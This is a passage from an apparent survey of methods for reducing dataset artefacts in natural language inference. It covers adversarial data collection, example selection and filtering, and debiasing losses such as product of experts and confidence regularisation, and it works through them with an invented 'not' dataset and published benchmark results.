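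ANLI does less well as a replacement for ordinary data. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on single datasets and tested it on challenge sets and four general NLI datasets. With ANLI alone, it averaged 70.2% on the challenge sets and 57.3% on the general datasets, compared with 77.8% and 62.0% with MultiNLI alone. Some of the difference is due to MultiNLI being more than twice as large. Adding ANLI to three other datasets raised the challenge-set average from 79.3% to 80.7% and the general average from 61.8% to 63.4%.

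Kaushik and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of asking workers to fool a model in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions either in the usual way or with a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied collection of ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues (2021) got a more favourable result in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They ran 20 rounds of NLI collection, with and without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test set written by experts.

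Differences in how much of the task the new examples cover help reconcile these results. Jia and Liang varied little except the words they filled in. Workers who face one fixed model, as in the question-answering study, tend to reuse whatever fools it, so the data contain too many examples of that kind and too few of others. Retraining the model between rounds stops the old tricks from working and makes workers look for new ones, but three rounds over thousands of passages still leave many gaps. Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages, so their workers could cover most of what one might ask about each, and the expert test set drew on the same passages. Their result supports collecting data over many rounds within a narrow domain, but the cost of doing the same for a whole task is less clear.

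The difficulty of new examples also depends on the model they were written to fool. RoBERTa was the target in ANLI's second and third rounds. After training on all three rounds, it scored lower on those two than XLNet, another pretrained model, and no higher than the older BERT, although it beat BERT by five points on MultiNLI. Some of ANLI's difficulty is therefore specific to RoBERTa, and training on those examples would help another model less.

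### Why perturbation training can backfire

Training on small perturbations might seem to help too, since a model that relies on a superficial clue ought to be easy to upset. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that it can have the opposite effect. They consider a linear model with weights θ and an attacker who may change the input by at most ε, measured in some norm p. For normally distributed data, the loss under attack is

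$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

where σ_θ² is the ordinary squared error, c₁ is √(2/π) and c₂ is 1 − c₁². The attack thus works like a penalty on the size of the weights, and a model can often reduce that penalty by using spurious features.

When a real feature and a spurious one are almost always equal in the training data, a model can put a weight of 1 on the real feature, or 0.5 on each, and make nearly the same predictions. If the attacker's budget limits the straight-line distance between the old and new input (p = 2), the penalty depends on the length of the weight vector. Splitting the weight cuts that length from 1 to 0.71, so training favours the split. If the budget limits the sum of the changes (p = 1), the relevant size falls from 1 to 0.5. If it limits only the largest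 single change (p = ∞), the size stays at 1, so splitting has no advantage unless the spurious feature has a larger scale and needs less weight for the same effect.

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 image classifiers that had gone through perturbation training, ten with the budget p = 2 and ten with p = ∞. One test uses pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds, which match the bird in 95% of the training pictures. All ten p = 2 models lost more accuracy on mismatched backgrounds than ordinary models did, as did six of the p = ∞ models. On another set of pictures with swapped backgrounds, the same was true of nine p = 2 models and five p = ∞ models. The differences between the two budgets agree with the theory, which makes it a more credible explanation.

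This is a reason for caution with language models, but it has not yet been shown for them. It may not carry over to text, because a background fills much of a picture and an attacker can alter it gradually, whereas a word such as "not" is either present or absent. The limited evidence from text suggests that perturbation training has little effect either way. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) applied it to BERT on SQuAD and tested the model on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The model did better than before, but mostly because it had improved on SQuAD in general. It was little more resistant to the distractors.

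## Selecting which existing examples to train on

Choosing which existing examples to train on can weaken an artefact without anyone writing new examples. Large datasets often already contain the counter-pattern examples a model needs, but too few to make much difference in training. Selection increases their influence by removing other examples, duplicating the counter-pattern ones or training on them for longer. It uses computing time instead of paid crowd work. Finding the counter-pattern examples is hard when nobody knows what the artefact is.

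### Balancing known groups

When the artefact is known, the simplest method is subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest. In the invented dataset, this keeps 100 pairs from each of the four cells and discards 600 of the 1,000 pairs. The accuracy of the "not" rule then falls from 80% to 50%.

Real data would lose a larger share of its examples. The smallest of the six MultiNLI groups that Sagawa and colleagues used has 1,521 examples, so cutting every group to that size would leave 9,126, or about 4% of the training set. As *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) explains, the groups are based on only four negation words ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing"), so even this cut would not balance "not" across the labels.

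In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling and group reweighting with more complicated methods on two image and two text datasets. These two ways of balancing the data did about as well as the other methods, with two exceptions, which they attribute to lost data. Subsampling discards many examples, and reweighting has a similar effect on MultiNLI, where training lasts only a few epochs (passes through the data). They suspect that balancing works only in simpler cases, where the spurious correlation holds for a large majority of the examples.

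One can also copy the rare examples and keep the rest. Chen (2024), in *No More Distractions*, proposes adaptive up-sampling, which scores each token with the same z statistic that Wu and colleagues used to filter generated text:

1. Find the ten tokens with the highest scores.
2. For each token, calculate how many more examples with its rarer labels would make the labels equally common.
3. Add a fifth of that number, copied at random from existing examples.
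4. Recalculate and repeat, because a copied example may contain several of the tokens, and balancing one can unbalance another.

In the invented dataset, balancing "not" would mean copying entailments that contain it until there were 400 instead of 100, which would bring the set to 1,300 pairs. The presence of "not" would no longer help a model predict the label, but its absence still would, because the pairs without it would not change. On SNLI, ten rounds increased the training set from 550,152 to 597,580 examples, and the accuracy of an ELECTRA-Small model on ordinary SNLI rose from 89.1% to 89.7%. Where "sleeping" appeared with a label other than its usual one, accuracy rose from 85% to 89%.

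It is doubtful that the balancing caused the overall gain. Accuracy on test pairs containing any of the ten tokens rose by only 0.3 points, so pairs without them must have improved more. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain this. Chen tested only on SNLI, so the experiment has no out-of-distribution result. Many other tokens in the training set also still predicted a label.

### Filtering out predictable examples

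AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, does not need a list of artefacts. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it to clean a dataset of fill-in-the-blank puzzles, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It assumes that if a simple classifier can predict an example's label from other examples, a shared artefact is probably responsible. It works as follows:

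1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data (10% for SNLI) and set that part aside. Use the model to convert each remaining example into a fixed vector.
2. Split these examples at random. Train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and have it predict the labels in the other. Do this for many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of predictions for it that were correct when it was held out.
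4. Remove a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples, sparing any below a threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the dataset reaches its target size or too few examples exceed the threshold.

Suppose the vectors for the invented dataset recorded only whether "not" was present. The classifiers would get the 800 pattern-following pairs right and the other 200 wrong, so AFLite would remove pairs from the two cells of 400. Once those cells had shrunk to about 100 each, "not" would no longer predict the label and the filtering would stop. The result would be much like subsampling, but nobody would need to identify the artefact first. Real vectors contain many clues, including some that are relevant to the task, so AFLite also removes examples that the classifiers get right for legitimate reasons.

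Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and trained RoBERTa-large on what was left. These are some of the accuracies on out-of-distribution tests, averaged over five runs:

| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | AFLite 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, complete phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
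| NLI Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9 | 68.4 | 79.1 |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.5 |

The gains on HANS are large, although the complete-phrase result varied widely between runs. The HANS figures include only pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so a model that had only become more reluctant to answer "entailment" would also improve on them. On the other tests, which cover a range of linguistic skills and distractions, training on the filtered set gave scores within about three points of training on the full set. Filtering also raised scores on Adversarial NLI, measured after further fine-tuning on each round's training data, from 58.5% to 65.1% on the first round but by less than three points on the later two.

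Le Bras and colleagues also proposed using filtered datasets as harder benchmarks. Stricter filtering left 92,000 SNLI training examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original development set to 62.6% on the filtered one. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the original development set after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples.

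The filtered test is harder, however, but not necessarily fairer. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had removed examples that were easy for people too. RoBERTa's score also depended on which model's vectors were used for filtering. It was 62.6% with RoBERTa's own vectors, 71.4% with BERT's and 78.9% with an older network's, so the low score is partly due to selecting examples that are hard for RoBERTa. Filtering did not remove every artefact either, since a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis still scored 48.5%, down from 72.0%.

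In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) dispute an assumption behind many such methods, that the main model treats "biased" examples as a bias-only model does. They tested this on MultiNLI and FEVER, using bias-only models that saw only part of the input or had limited capacity. In a third to a half of cases, the bias-only model failed to predict what the main model would do, and the two based their decisions on very different parts of the input. For example, "The museum is open today" contradicts "The museum is not open today". A model can guess the label from the word "not" alone, but it can still learn from the pair by comparing the sentences. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data, and that deleting them would waste more. In the SNLI results, randomly dropping two thirds of the examples lowered RoBERTa's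 score on the first HANS test by 32 points, which shows how much the quantity of data can matter.

### Following examples through training

A model's predictions during training give more information than a single score for predictability. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, train a model for E epochs and record p_i(e), the probability it gives to the correct label of example i after epoch e. The mean is the example's confidence and the standard deviation is its variability:

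$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{p_i(1) + \dots + p_i(E)}{E}, \qquad \text{variability}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_i(e) - \text{confidence}_i\right)^2}$$

Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Three pairs from the invented dataset might look like this after four epochs:

| Pair | Probability of the given label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
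| Contradiction with "not" | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | Easy to learn |
| Entailment with "not" | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| Contradiction with "not", wrongly labelled entailment | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Hard to learn |

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large from scratch on the third of each dataset with the highest variability, and compared it with the full dataset and a random third. In the table, each cell gives the accuracies in that order:

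| Training data | In-distribution: all / random / ambiguous | Out-of-distribution test | Out-of-distribution: all / random / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 79.7 / 73.3 / 78.7 | Winograd Schema Challenge | 86.0 / 85.6 / 87.6 |
| SNLI | 92.0 / 91.3 / 92.2 | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8 / 60.4 / 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | 90.2 / 89.8 / 90.1 | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0 / 64.6 / 66.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 93.7 / 92.7 / 93.8 | SQuAD with distractor sentences | 81.7 / 78.3 / 83.9 |

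Training on the ambiguous third gave scores about two points higher than training on the full dataset on every out-of-distribution test, and at most one point lower in-distribution. On WinoGrande it also did better than training on an AFLite subset of the same size, which gave 76.8% in-distribution and 86.6% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. The gains are consistent but small, and the SNLI and MultiNLI figures are the best of three runs. NLI Diagnostics covers many linguistic phenomena and does not target a particular shortcut, so the results are better evidence of general robustness than of reduced reliance on any one artefact.

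Some easy examples were necessary. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, it performed at chance, although it could learn from random subsets of similar size. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples fixed this, but adding too many lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. The method doesn't save computing time, because making the map requires training a model on the full dataset first.

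### Hard examples and wrong labels

A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gives a low probability to the label "entailment" when a correctly labelled example contains "not", and also when a contradiction has been mislabelled as entailment. Training more on hard examples can therefore mean training more on labelling errors.

To measure how common these errors are, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained RoBERTa, and used the confidence scores to train a simple detector of wrong labels. A similar detector for SNLI flagged about 15,000 of some 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, and judged 76% of the flagged examples in it to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others. Variability helps to identify errors, because a wrong label tends to have a consistently low probability,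 while the probability of a difficult but correct one fluctuates. The separation is imperfect. Some flipped examples also moved towards higher variability, and a correct counter-pattern example that the model never learns is grouped with the errors.

Work on images supports using more than difficulty alone. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) combines difficulty with the uncertainty of predictions early in training. In a dataset with deliberately wrong labels, nearly all of the first 10% of examples it removed were mislabelled. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) treats dataset bias as a problem of mislabelled samples. On text, it raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points on MultiNLI and 14.8 on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Those gains were for models already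 corrected with Just Train Twice, a method that gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong.

### A second round on forgotten examples

If rare examples are useful but a model cannot learn from them alone, it can be trained on the whole dataset first and then on those examples. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach with forgettable examples, which a model either classifies correctly and later gets wrong, or never gets right. To find them, the researchers train a weak network, which averages the word vectors in each sentence, for five epochs. They then train BERT for three epochs on all the data and, at a lower learning rate, for three more on only the forgettable examples.

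The weak network does find counter-pattern examples. In MultiNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions contain a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%, so the artefact has practically disappeared. The second round had these effects on BERT's accuracy:

| Training data | Share used in the second round | In-distribution: before / after | Challenge set | Challenge set: before / after |
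|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 16% | 84.4 / 83.1 | HANS | 62.9 / 70.5 |
| Quora Question Pairs | 19% | 90.9 / 89.0 | PAWS | 34.5 / 48.8 |
| FEVER | 31% | 86.1 / 87.1 | FEVER Symmetric | 57.7 / 61.0 |

A second round of training on the same number of random MultiNLI examples raised accuracy on HANS only to 63.6%, so the choice of examples matters. The method also helped larger models, with XLNet-large rising from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS and from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS.

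Part of the HANS gain may be a change in how readily the model answers "entailment". Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT could already separate many of the entailments from the non-entailments before the second round, but only with a very high probability cut-off for "entailment". Afterwards, the usual cut-off of 0.5 worked best. The answers did improve, but BERT could have made this change without learning much more about sentence structure. On PAWS, BERT's 48.8% is still below the roughly 69% it would get by calling every pair a non-paraphrase.

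The gains did not extend to the Stress tests, Adversarial NLI or the hard subset of MultiNLI. Accuracy on the hard subset rose, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when the researchers identified the forgettable examples using a network given only the hypothesis. Choosing that network requires knowing that the hypothesis contains clues, but the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

Skipping the first round did much more harm. After training only on the 17,748 examples that BERT itself forgot, BERT scored 49.6% on MultiNLI and 37.9% on HANS. After training on the same number of random examples, it scored 74.7% and 50.8%.

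### Removing the hard examples that contain the artefact

Recent research on data pruning, which removes examples to make training cheaper, complicates the advice to keep hard examples. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, argue that a model learns a shortcut mainly from examples that contain the artefact and are hard to classify without it. Most of their experiments use images, but they also test the idea on text. They removed every example with a negation word from their MultiNLI training set, leaving 191,504, and then added the word "never" to the end of just 100 contradictions. To measure the damage, they added "never" to neutral and entailed test examples:

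| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No "never" added | 67.4% |
| "never" added to the 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| "never" added to the 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

This is probably because a model can classify the easy contradictions from their content, so "never" does little to reduce the loss. In the hard ones, "never" is the simplest clue available. The result is striking because 100 examples are only 0.05% of the training set, and it suggests that counting how often a word occurs with each label is a poor way to predict how much harm the word will do.

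The remedy is to remove the hardest examples that follow the artefact. In the invented dataset, suppose 40 of the 400 contradictions with "not" are hard to recognise from their meaning. Removing them barely changes the correlation, because the "not" rule still scores 79% on the remaining 960 pairs. If the remedy works, it is because the removed pairs are the ones the model would find hardest to classify without the clue.

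On ordinary MultiNLI, this kind of pruning raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. But Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to find the examples with negation words, which requires knowing the artefact. They also offer a version without group labels, which prunes the hardest examples in each class, but they tested it on images in which the artefact was too weak to make the examples containing it noticeably easier. In MultiNLI, the examples with negation are concentrated among the easy ones, so pruning the hardest examples regardless of group would mainly remove examples without the artefact.

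The broadest comparison also gives reason for caution about text. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested several selection rules on eight image datasets and on MultiNLI and CivilComments. One rule keeps the examples with the largest gap between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. When they kept 40% of the data, this rule gave better worst-group accuracy than random selection on six of the image datasets, but much worse on both text datasets. BERT's worst-group accuracy was as follows:

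| 40% of the training data | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.5 | 77.4 |
| Hardest examples | 46.0 | 63.0 |
| Spread across levels of difficulty | 65.6 | 51.7 |
| Groups as equal as possible | 57.6 | 72.0 |

No rule in this table beats random selection on both text datasets. Even balancing the groups did worse than random selection, although the balance was only partial because the smallest groups had too few examples to fill an equal share of such a large subset. On two image datasets, Dharmasiri and colleagues also kept the group sizes fixed and varied which examples they took from each group. Choosing the hardest examples worked no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Equal groups are therefore not enough to make a model robust, which may be partly because some of the hard examples are mislabelled or very unusual.

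Other recent methods try to separate the difficulty of the task from the effect of the artefact, but they have been tested on images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) trains one model to learn the artefact and another to learn what is left, then scores each example with both. Training on 10% of Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on mostly matching backgrounds, gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training on the full set. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for counter-pattern examples after training by applying a fixed perturbation to each input and checking whether the prediction flips. Memorised examples flip more often than those that follow a shared rule. Using these flips to rebalance the training set raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds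 from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using true group labels. Choosing a suitable perturbation would be harder for text, where changing one word can change the correct label.

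## Changing the loss when the artefact is known

Changing the loss lets researchers train on every example in a dataset, including those that contain the artefact. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, argue for this approach using the example of the word "not". Deleting the word from the training sentences would often destroy their meaning. The problem is the word's strong association with one label in the training data, and a loss can discount that association without changing the sentences. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, add that when somebody discovers another artefact, researchers can keep the old dataset and adjust the training.

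Both groups first train a bias-only model on features chosen to capture the artefact. They then freeze it, use its predictions to adjust the main model's loss, and discard it after training. If the clues are in the hypothesis, the bias-only model can take only the hypothesis as input. If the artefact is word overlap, it can use a few measurements, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Choosing these features requires some idea of what the artefact is, although a weak learner can sometimes replace a hand-built bias-only model.

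For the invented dataset, the bias-only model checks only whether the hypothesis contains "not", and gives a probability of 0.8 to the label that the word's presence or absence predicts. The probability it gives to the correct label, p_b, is therefore 0.8 for the 800 pairs that follow the pattern and 0.2 for the 200 that go against it. If p_m is the main model's probability for the correct label, its ordinary loss on a pair is −ln p_m.

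### Giving predictable examples less weight

The simplest method multiplies each example's loss by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the wrong labels:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = -(1-p_b)\,\ln p_m$$

In the invented dataset, every pair stays in the training set, but the 800 pattern-following pairs get a weight of 0.2 each and the 200 counter-pattern pairs get 0.8 each, so each group has a total weight of 160. A main model that adopts the "not" rule now has a weighted average loss of 0.92, which is higher than the 0.69 it would get by giving each label a probability of 0.5.

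The balance is exact here because there are two labels and the bias-only model's probabilities match the real proportions. If a share p of the examples follows the pattern, the examples that follow it and the examples that break it each have a total weight proportional to p(1 − p).

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, generalise this with an exponent γ that controls the strength of the correction. They call the result the debiased focal loss:

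$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_m$$

| γ | Total weight of the 800 pairs | Total weight of the 200 pairs | Weighted accuracy of the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| 1 (reweighting) | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 2 | 32 | 128 | 20% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 102.4 | 6% |

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2 by default. On the invented dataset, that setting reverses the correlation, so a model could lower its loss by treating "not" as a sign of entailment. The same setting is less extreme with three labels, as in MultiNLI. Suppose a clue points to the correct label half the time and the other two labels are equally likely. In the weighted data, it would point to the correct label 40% of the time with γ = 1 and 31% with γ = 2, which is close to the 33% expected by chance. The best exponent therefore depends on how strong the artefact is, which makes it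 hard to choose without suitable data for tuning.

Weights can also be computed directly from word counts. For FEVER, Schuster and colleagues solved an optimisation problem to find weights that offset the link between labels and telltale phrases in the claims. In *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), these weights raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER Symmetric from 57.9% to 61.7%, as much as the more elaborate product of experts did.

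### Multiplying the two predictions

Product of experts, which all three of the groups behind these losses proposed at about the same time, leaves the weights alone. During training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label k and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The loss uses the combined probability of the correct label:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_b\,p_m}{\sum_k p_b(k)\,p_m(k)}, \qquad L_{\text{product}} = -\ln \hat{p}$$

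Only the main model learns from this loss, and it makes predictions alone after training.

The combined prediction already includes the artefact, so the main model doesn't lower the loss by learning it again. If the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5, the combined prediction is the same as the bias-only model's, with an average loss of 0.50 on the invented dataset. If the main model also learns the "not" rule, the combined prediction becomes overconfident. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.94 on pairs that follow the pattern and 0.06 on the others, and the average loss rises to 0.62, whereas in ordinary training learning the rule lowers the loss.

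The gradients show how this affects individual pairs. A model computes a score for each label, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Under this loss, the gradient on the correct label's logit has a size of 1 − p̂. For a pair where the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6:

| Training | Combined probability of the correct label | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
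| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Product of experts, p_b = 0.8 | 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08) = 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Product of experts, p_b = 0.2 | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.27 | 0.73 |

The main model therefore learns about five times as much from the counter-pattern pair. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. The gradient falls to zero as p_b approaches 1.

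He and colleagues point out that if the artefact predicts the label perfectly in every training example, the main model learns nothing, and the only remedy is more data. When the artefact is less predictive, the method can work with only a vague idea of what it is. To test this, they put the name of a label in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The name was correct in a chosen share of the training examples and random in the rest. When the share was 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points on test examples with random label names. Models trained with product of experts lost at most about five, even though the bias-only model was just a classifier that read the whole hypothesis.

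They also compared the loss with deleting every example that the bias-only model classified correctly. With a hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model, BERT scored 84.3% on MultiNLI after training with product of experts, 65.5% after the deletions and 84.5% after ordinary training. This is good evidence for discounting predictable examples rather than deleting them.

The term "product of experts" has since been used more loosely. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to, instead of multiplying predictions. In the invented dataset, the highest probability is 0.8 for every pair, so every example would get the same weight and the method would have no effect. With ELECTRA-Small on SNLI, accuracy went from 89.3% to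 89.1%, and agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Lower agreement is weak evidence of less reliance on artefacts, particularly as this loss does not distinguish examples that follow a pattern from those that go against it.

### Learning when to trust the bias-only model

Multiplying the predictions is justified if the artefact and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by adding an artificial token to the start of each MultiNLI hypothesis. In one version, the token matches the label 80% of the time. In another, it matches only 3% of the time, so it almost rules out one label. In the last version, the token is informative for only 80% of the examples, and another token at the end of the hypothesis reveals which ones. The bias-only model sees only the token at the start.

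They trained a recurrent network on each version and tested it with random tokens:

| Loss | Token suggests a label | Token rules out a label | Token is sometimes informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned mixin with entropy term | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
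| Ordinary, with random tokens in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting does badly when the token rules out a label. The bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 in almost every example, so almost all examples get the same weight. Reweighting raises the ruled-out label's share of the total training weight only from 3% to under 6%.

Product of experts has trouble when the token is only sometimes informative. The main model can distinguish the examples in which the token is random, but the loss still multiplies in the bias-only model's prediction, so the main model learns to cancel it out. On these examples, it assigns an average probability of 22.5% to the label the token indicates, when an unbiased model would assign 33%.

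The learned mixin avoids this by adding a factor g that the main model sets for each input x:

$$\hat{p}(k) \propto p_m(k)\,p_b(k)^{g(x)}$$

This is product of experts when g = 1 and ordinary training when g = 0. The model computes g from its last hidden layer, using a function whose output is never negative. In the test above, it set g to about 0 when the token was random and about 1.9 when the token was informative.

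This freedom creates a new problem, because the main model can set g to zero everywhere and learn the artefact itself. On the invented dataset, a main model that ignores "not" and sets g to 1 has a loss of 0.50. A model that follows the "not" rule and sets g to 0 has exactly the same loss, so training has no reason to prefer the better one. Clark and colleagues therefore add a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

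$$R = w\,H\!\left(\frac{p_b(k)^{g(x)}}{\sum_j p_b(j)^{g(x)}}\right)$$

For the "not" model, the entropy is 0.69 when g = 0, 0.50 when g = 1 and 0.22 when g = 2. The penalty thus discourages the model from switching the bias-only model off, but it also favours values of g that are too high. With g = 2, the main model would get the lowest loss by treating "not" as a sign of entailment, which again reverses the artefact.

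On SQuAD passages with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, g averaged 0.13 without the penalty, and F1 stayed at about 42. With the penalty, g averaged 5.16 and F1 rose to 51.8, compared with 47.2 for product of experts. Reweighting did not help. The penalty also lowered F1 on ordinary SQuAD from 80.6 to 75.9. Its gains are probably overstated, because Clark and colleagues chose its strength, w, using the test sets.

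### Lowering the model's confidence

All of these losses reduce how much the main model learns from predictable examples. Utama and colleagues wanted it to learn from every example but to be less certain about the predictable ones. Their method, confidence regularisation, works as follows:

1. Train a teacher, which has the same architecture as the main model, in the ordinary way. Record the probability t(k) it gives to each label of each training example.
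2. Get p_b for each example from a bias-only model.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities according to p_b.
4. Train the main model to reproduce the flattened probabilities instead of the original labels.

The flattening uses this formula:

$$s(k) = \frac{t(k)^{\,1-p_b}}{\sum_j t(j)^{\,1-p_b}}$$

If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for every pair in the invented dataset, the target probability of the correct label becomes 0.64 for pairs that follow the pattern and 0.91 for those that go against it. Across the 500 pairs with "not", the target probability of contradiction averages 0.53, compared with 0.80 under the original labels. The artefact has nearly disappeared from the targets, but every pair keeps its full weight and the correct label still has the highest target probability.

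Training on a teacher's unflattened probabilities by itself raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 64.4%, so nearly half of the full method's eight-point gain on HANS may have little to do with the artefact. The full method also reduced the average gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy on MultiNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

### Masking the words that a prediction depends on

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, short for divergence-based regularisation, also ask for less confidence in suspect clues, but they select the words automatically. They fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way and use its gradients to find the three tokens that contribute most to each prediction. A small bias-only model then tries to predict the label from those tokens. The more confident it is, the more likely the method is to mask them. The main model's loss has an extra term for the difference between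 its predictions on the original text and the masked text:

$$L_{\text{DBR}} = -\ln p_m + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{original}}, p_{\text{masked}})$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two probability distributions differ. BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 77.0% to 78.8% on the hard subset of MultiNLI. Masking the tokens in every example gave smaller gains.

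The method assumes that the most influential words are shortcuts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong, since "excellent" in a film review is both influential and relevant. The same is true of "not". "The museum is not open today" contradicts the premise "The museum is open today" only because of "not", yet the extra term encourages the model to give the same answer when that word is masked.

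The bias-only model classified about 97% of a sample of MultiNLI training examples correctly using three words from each, but those words came from a model that had already trained on the same examples and their labels. The high score may therefore reflect how the method selects words more than how many artefacts the dataset contains.

### The trade-off between MultiNLI and HANS

Li and colleagues' paper compares these methods, but its figures for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation come from experiments in which the artefact was unknown and a weak learner served as the bias-only model. The next table lists them beside results from studies that designed the bias-only model around word overlap. All figures are for BERT.

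| Method | Known artefact, results from | MultiNLI, before / after | HANS, before / after | MultiNLI / HANS as listed by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | – | 84.5 / 62.4 |
| Reweighting | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 / 83.5 | 62.4 / 69.2 | 81.4 / 68.6 |
| Product of experts | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 / 83.0 | 62.4 / 67.9 | 80.7 / 68.5 |
| Learned mixin | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 / 84.3 | 62.4 / 64.0 | 84.3 / 64.0 |
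| Learned mixin with entropy term | Clark and colleagues | 84.2 / 84.0 | 62.4 / 66.2 | – |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 84.5 / 84.0 | 61.9 / 69.3 | – |
| Confidence regularisation | Utama and colleagues | 84.3 / 84.3 | 61.1 / 69.1 | 83.9 / 67.7 |
| DBR | – | – | – | 84.5 / 68.6 |

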